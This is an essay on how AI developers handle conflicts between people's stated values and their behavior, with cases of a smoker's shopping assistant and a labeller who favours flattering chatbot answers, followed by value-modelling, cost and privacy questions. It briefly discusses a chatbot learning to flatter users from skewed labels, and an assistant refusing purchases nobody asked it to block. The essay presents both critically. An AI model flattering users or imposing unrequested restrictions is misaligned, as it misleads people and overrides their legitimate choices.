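When a person's stated values and behavior conflict, a developer can go by the behavior, go by the statement, or ask the person to resolve the conflict. Two cases show how these rules differ. Daniel says his health matters more to him than almost anything, but he smokes every day. Mei labels chatbot answers and says that accuracy matters most, but she picked the answer that flattered the user in 15 of the 20 pairs that had one.

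If behavior overrides stated values, Daniel's shopping assistant keeps ordering cigarettes and never offers to help him quit. In Mei's case, the reward model learns to score flattery highly, and the chatbot then flatters strangers who had no say in this. But if addicted people smoke every day whatever they value, Daniel's daily smoking is equally likely whether or not he puts health first, so it cancels out of the formula.

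If the stated value overrides the behavior, the assistant might refuse to buy Daniel's cigarettes, even though he never asked it to refuse. People can care a great deal about their health and still not want software to restrict their choices. In Mei's case, the developer might reverse the 15 labels, assuming that the answers she rejected were more accurate. But the flattering answers may have been just as accurate and she may have used flattery to break ties, or she may not have been able to tell which answer was right.

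Developers can also overrule people's choices without considering anything those people have said. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which users had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Their reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed. This seems justified for dangerous requests, but it follows the researchers' values rather than the users' choices.

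Returning the conflict to the person works better in both cases, though the developer has to ask each person something different. Daniel almost certainly knows that smoking is bad for his health, so he would learn nothing from having the mismatch pointed out. The assistant should ask whether he wants help with quitting or wants to be left alone. He is an authority on that even if he can't explain why he smokes. If he asks the assistant to stop ordering cigarettes and then overrides it every evening, it can ask whether the arrangement still suits him.

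Mei probably doesn't know that she favours flattery. If told, she may deny it and say that those answers were more accurate. The developer can check this by removing only the compliments and asking her to choose again, preferably without reminding her of her earlier choices. If she switches in most pairs, the compliments influenced her earlier choices. She can then say whether the chatbot should learn from those choices, and her answer will be better informed than the one she gave at the start.

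Some tools already show people what a model has concluded about their preferences. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes a system that asks a user to choose between pairs of cars, infers which attributes matter most to them, and shows the result as a diagram. The user can correct the diagram, for example by moving price above number of passengers. *From Weights to Words* (2026) applies the same idea to preference models whose conclusions people can read and edit in ordinary language.

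A correction is also a statement, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as any other statement. The user who moves price to the top may go on choosing roomy, expensive cars. A developer's description of the conflict could also influence the answer, since Mei would react differently to "you prefer flattery" than to "you often chose the warmer answer". Showing her some of the pairs as well as the summary would let her judge for herself.

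A developer also can't ask people to resolve every conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a household robot shouldn't ask about the colour of the walls when it is supposed to be baking a cake. It makes sense to ask when the two sources support different actions and a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, but a conflict over bulleted lists can wait. For labels like Mei's, her answer also shouldn't be the only consideration, because the chatbot will be talking to other people.

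### What thick models of value filter out

Another way to handle Daniel's case is to decide in advance what can count as a value, as Edelman and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper on full-stack alignment. They argue that economists already do this when they set aside choices made under addiction or correct preferences for bias. A ranking of options doesn't show which conditions disqualify a choice, so somebody has to specify them. Edelman and colleagues would rather build such distinctions openly into the way a system represents values.

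They describe four ways to separate enduring values from passing preferences, which a developer can also combine:

- Restrict the form, as Moral Graph Elicitation does by accepting only constitutive criteria.
- Require a link to practice. The value must have come from grappling with real moral situations, or people must accept it as a justification for acting.
- Test its fitness. Considerations such as honesty, which stay useful across many people, times and situations, are more likely to be values than local tastes are.
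- Ask whether it improves on another value, for example by correcting an omission or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should take priority.

Smoking would fail most of these tests, and Daniel's concern for his health would pass them. Mei's stated concern for accuracy would also pass, which shows a gap in the method. The tests assess whether something is the right kind of thing to be a value, but a person can sincerely name a very good value that has no influence on their choices. The link to practice comes closest to ruling this out, but if the developer establishes it by asking for a story, they are still relying on what the person says.

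The paper deals at length with distortions such as slogans, social pressure and manipulation, but it doesn't discuss confabulation. It also warns that in a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The paper makes this point against systems that store values as loose text, but it applies equally to values cards, because a structured format doesn't show who supplied the content.

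Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question whether values elicited as attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse. Answering it would require comparing the elicited values with what people later choose and approve.

### Cost, privacy and situations without a past

Interviews take time and money. Keswani and colleagues paid each participant at least $20, and more for conversations longer than 45 minutes. That doesn't include the interviewers' time or the work of correcting transcripts. They suggest adding short interviews to cheaper surveys. Using a chatbot lowers the cost of the interview, but checking the answers with follow-up choices adds to the total. At a dollar per choice, the low end of Lambert's estimate, ten choices from each of 500 participants would cost about $5,000.

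A developer can save money by choosing questions well. Jeon and colleagues show how a robot could select the kind of feedback likely to be most informative, after allowing for the time a person needs to give it. In their simulations, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot had little information, and comparisons became more useful later. A similar order might work for values, with an interview to narrow the possibilities and then a few well-chosen comparisons to test those that remain. Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, and that nobody would think to test a person's integrity by pitting truth against kindness without already having some idea of what integrity is.

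Checking stated values against behavior can intrude on people's privacy. A father who tells an interviewer that he values unhurried time with his children has chosen what to reveal. To check his answer, the developer would need to know how he spends his evenings. That record would also contain things he never agreed to discuss, and might reveal things about his wife and children, who weren't interviewed. Even ordinary labels can reveal something about the people who provide them, since Movva and colleagues found that some preferences varied with annotators' country, gender and politics.

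For a shared target like the moral graph, the developer may not need everyone's records. Researchers could compare a few dozen volunteers' cards with their conduct to get a rough error rate for everyone else. That rate would probably be too low, because volunteers may be unusually consistent, or at least believe they are. A personal assistant needs information about one particular person. It could compare that person's cards with their conduct on their own device and show them the result before anyone else sees it. Participants could also make new choices during the study, which would reveal less about them than their existing records but would have fewer consequences.

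Some situations are so new that there is no behavior to check. Suppose a company offers to let people talk to a convincing imitation of a dead parent. Someone may say that what matters is whether it helps the family grieve, but nobody has a history of such decisions to compare that answer with. Edelman and colleagues regard new situations as a main reason for recording values along with their justifications, because a ranking of old options gives no guidance on a new one.

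That is an advantage, but it also means developers would rely most on stated reasons where they can check them least. Past behavior alone can't make up for this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that goals that fit past behavior equally well can lead to different choices in a new setting. A woman who has always kept her late mother's letters private may be protecting her mother's wishes or avoiding her own grief. Both motives fit her conduct so far, but they could lead to different answers about the imitation.

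The developer can still look for familiar cases that separate the two. If the woman readily shares old recordings that her mother was happy for people to hear, she is probably not just avoiding grief. Hypothetical choices can also help, as they do with railways that don't exist yet, though people may misjudge how they would feel. Once some families have used the imitation for a few months, the developer can learn from their behavior and ask the people who gave their reasons in advance whether they still stand by them.
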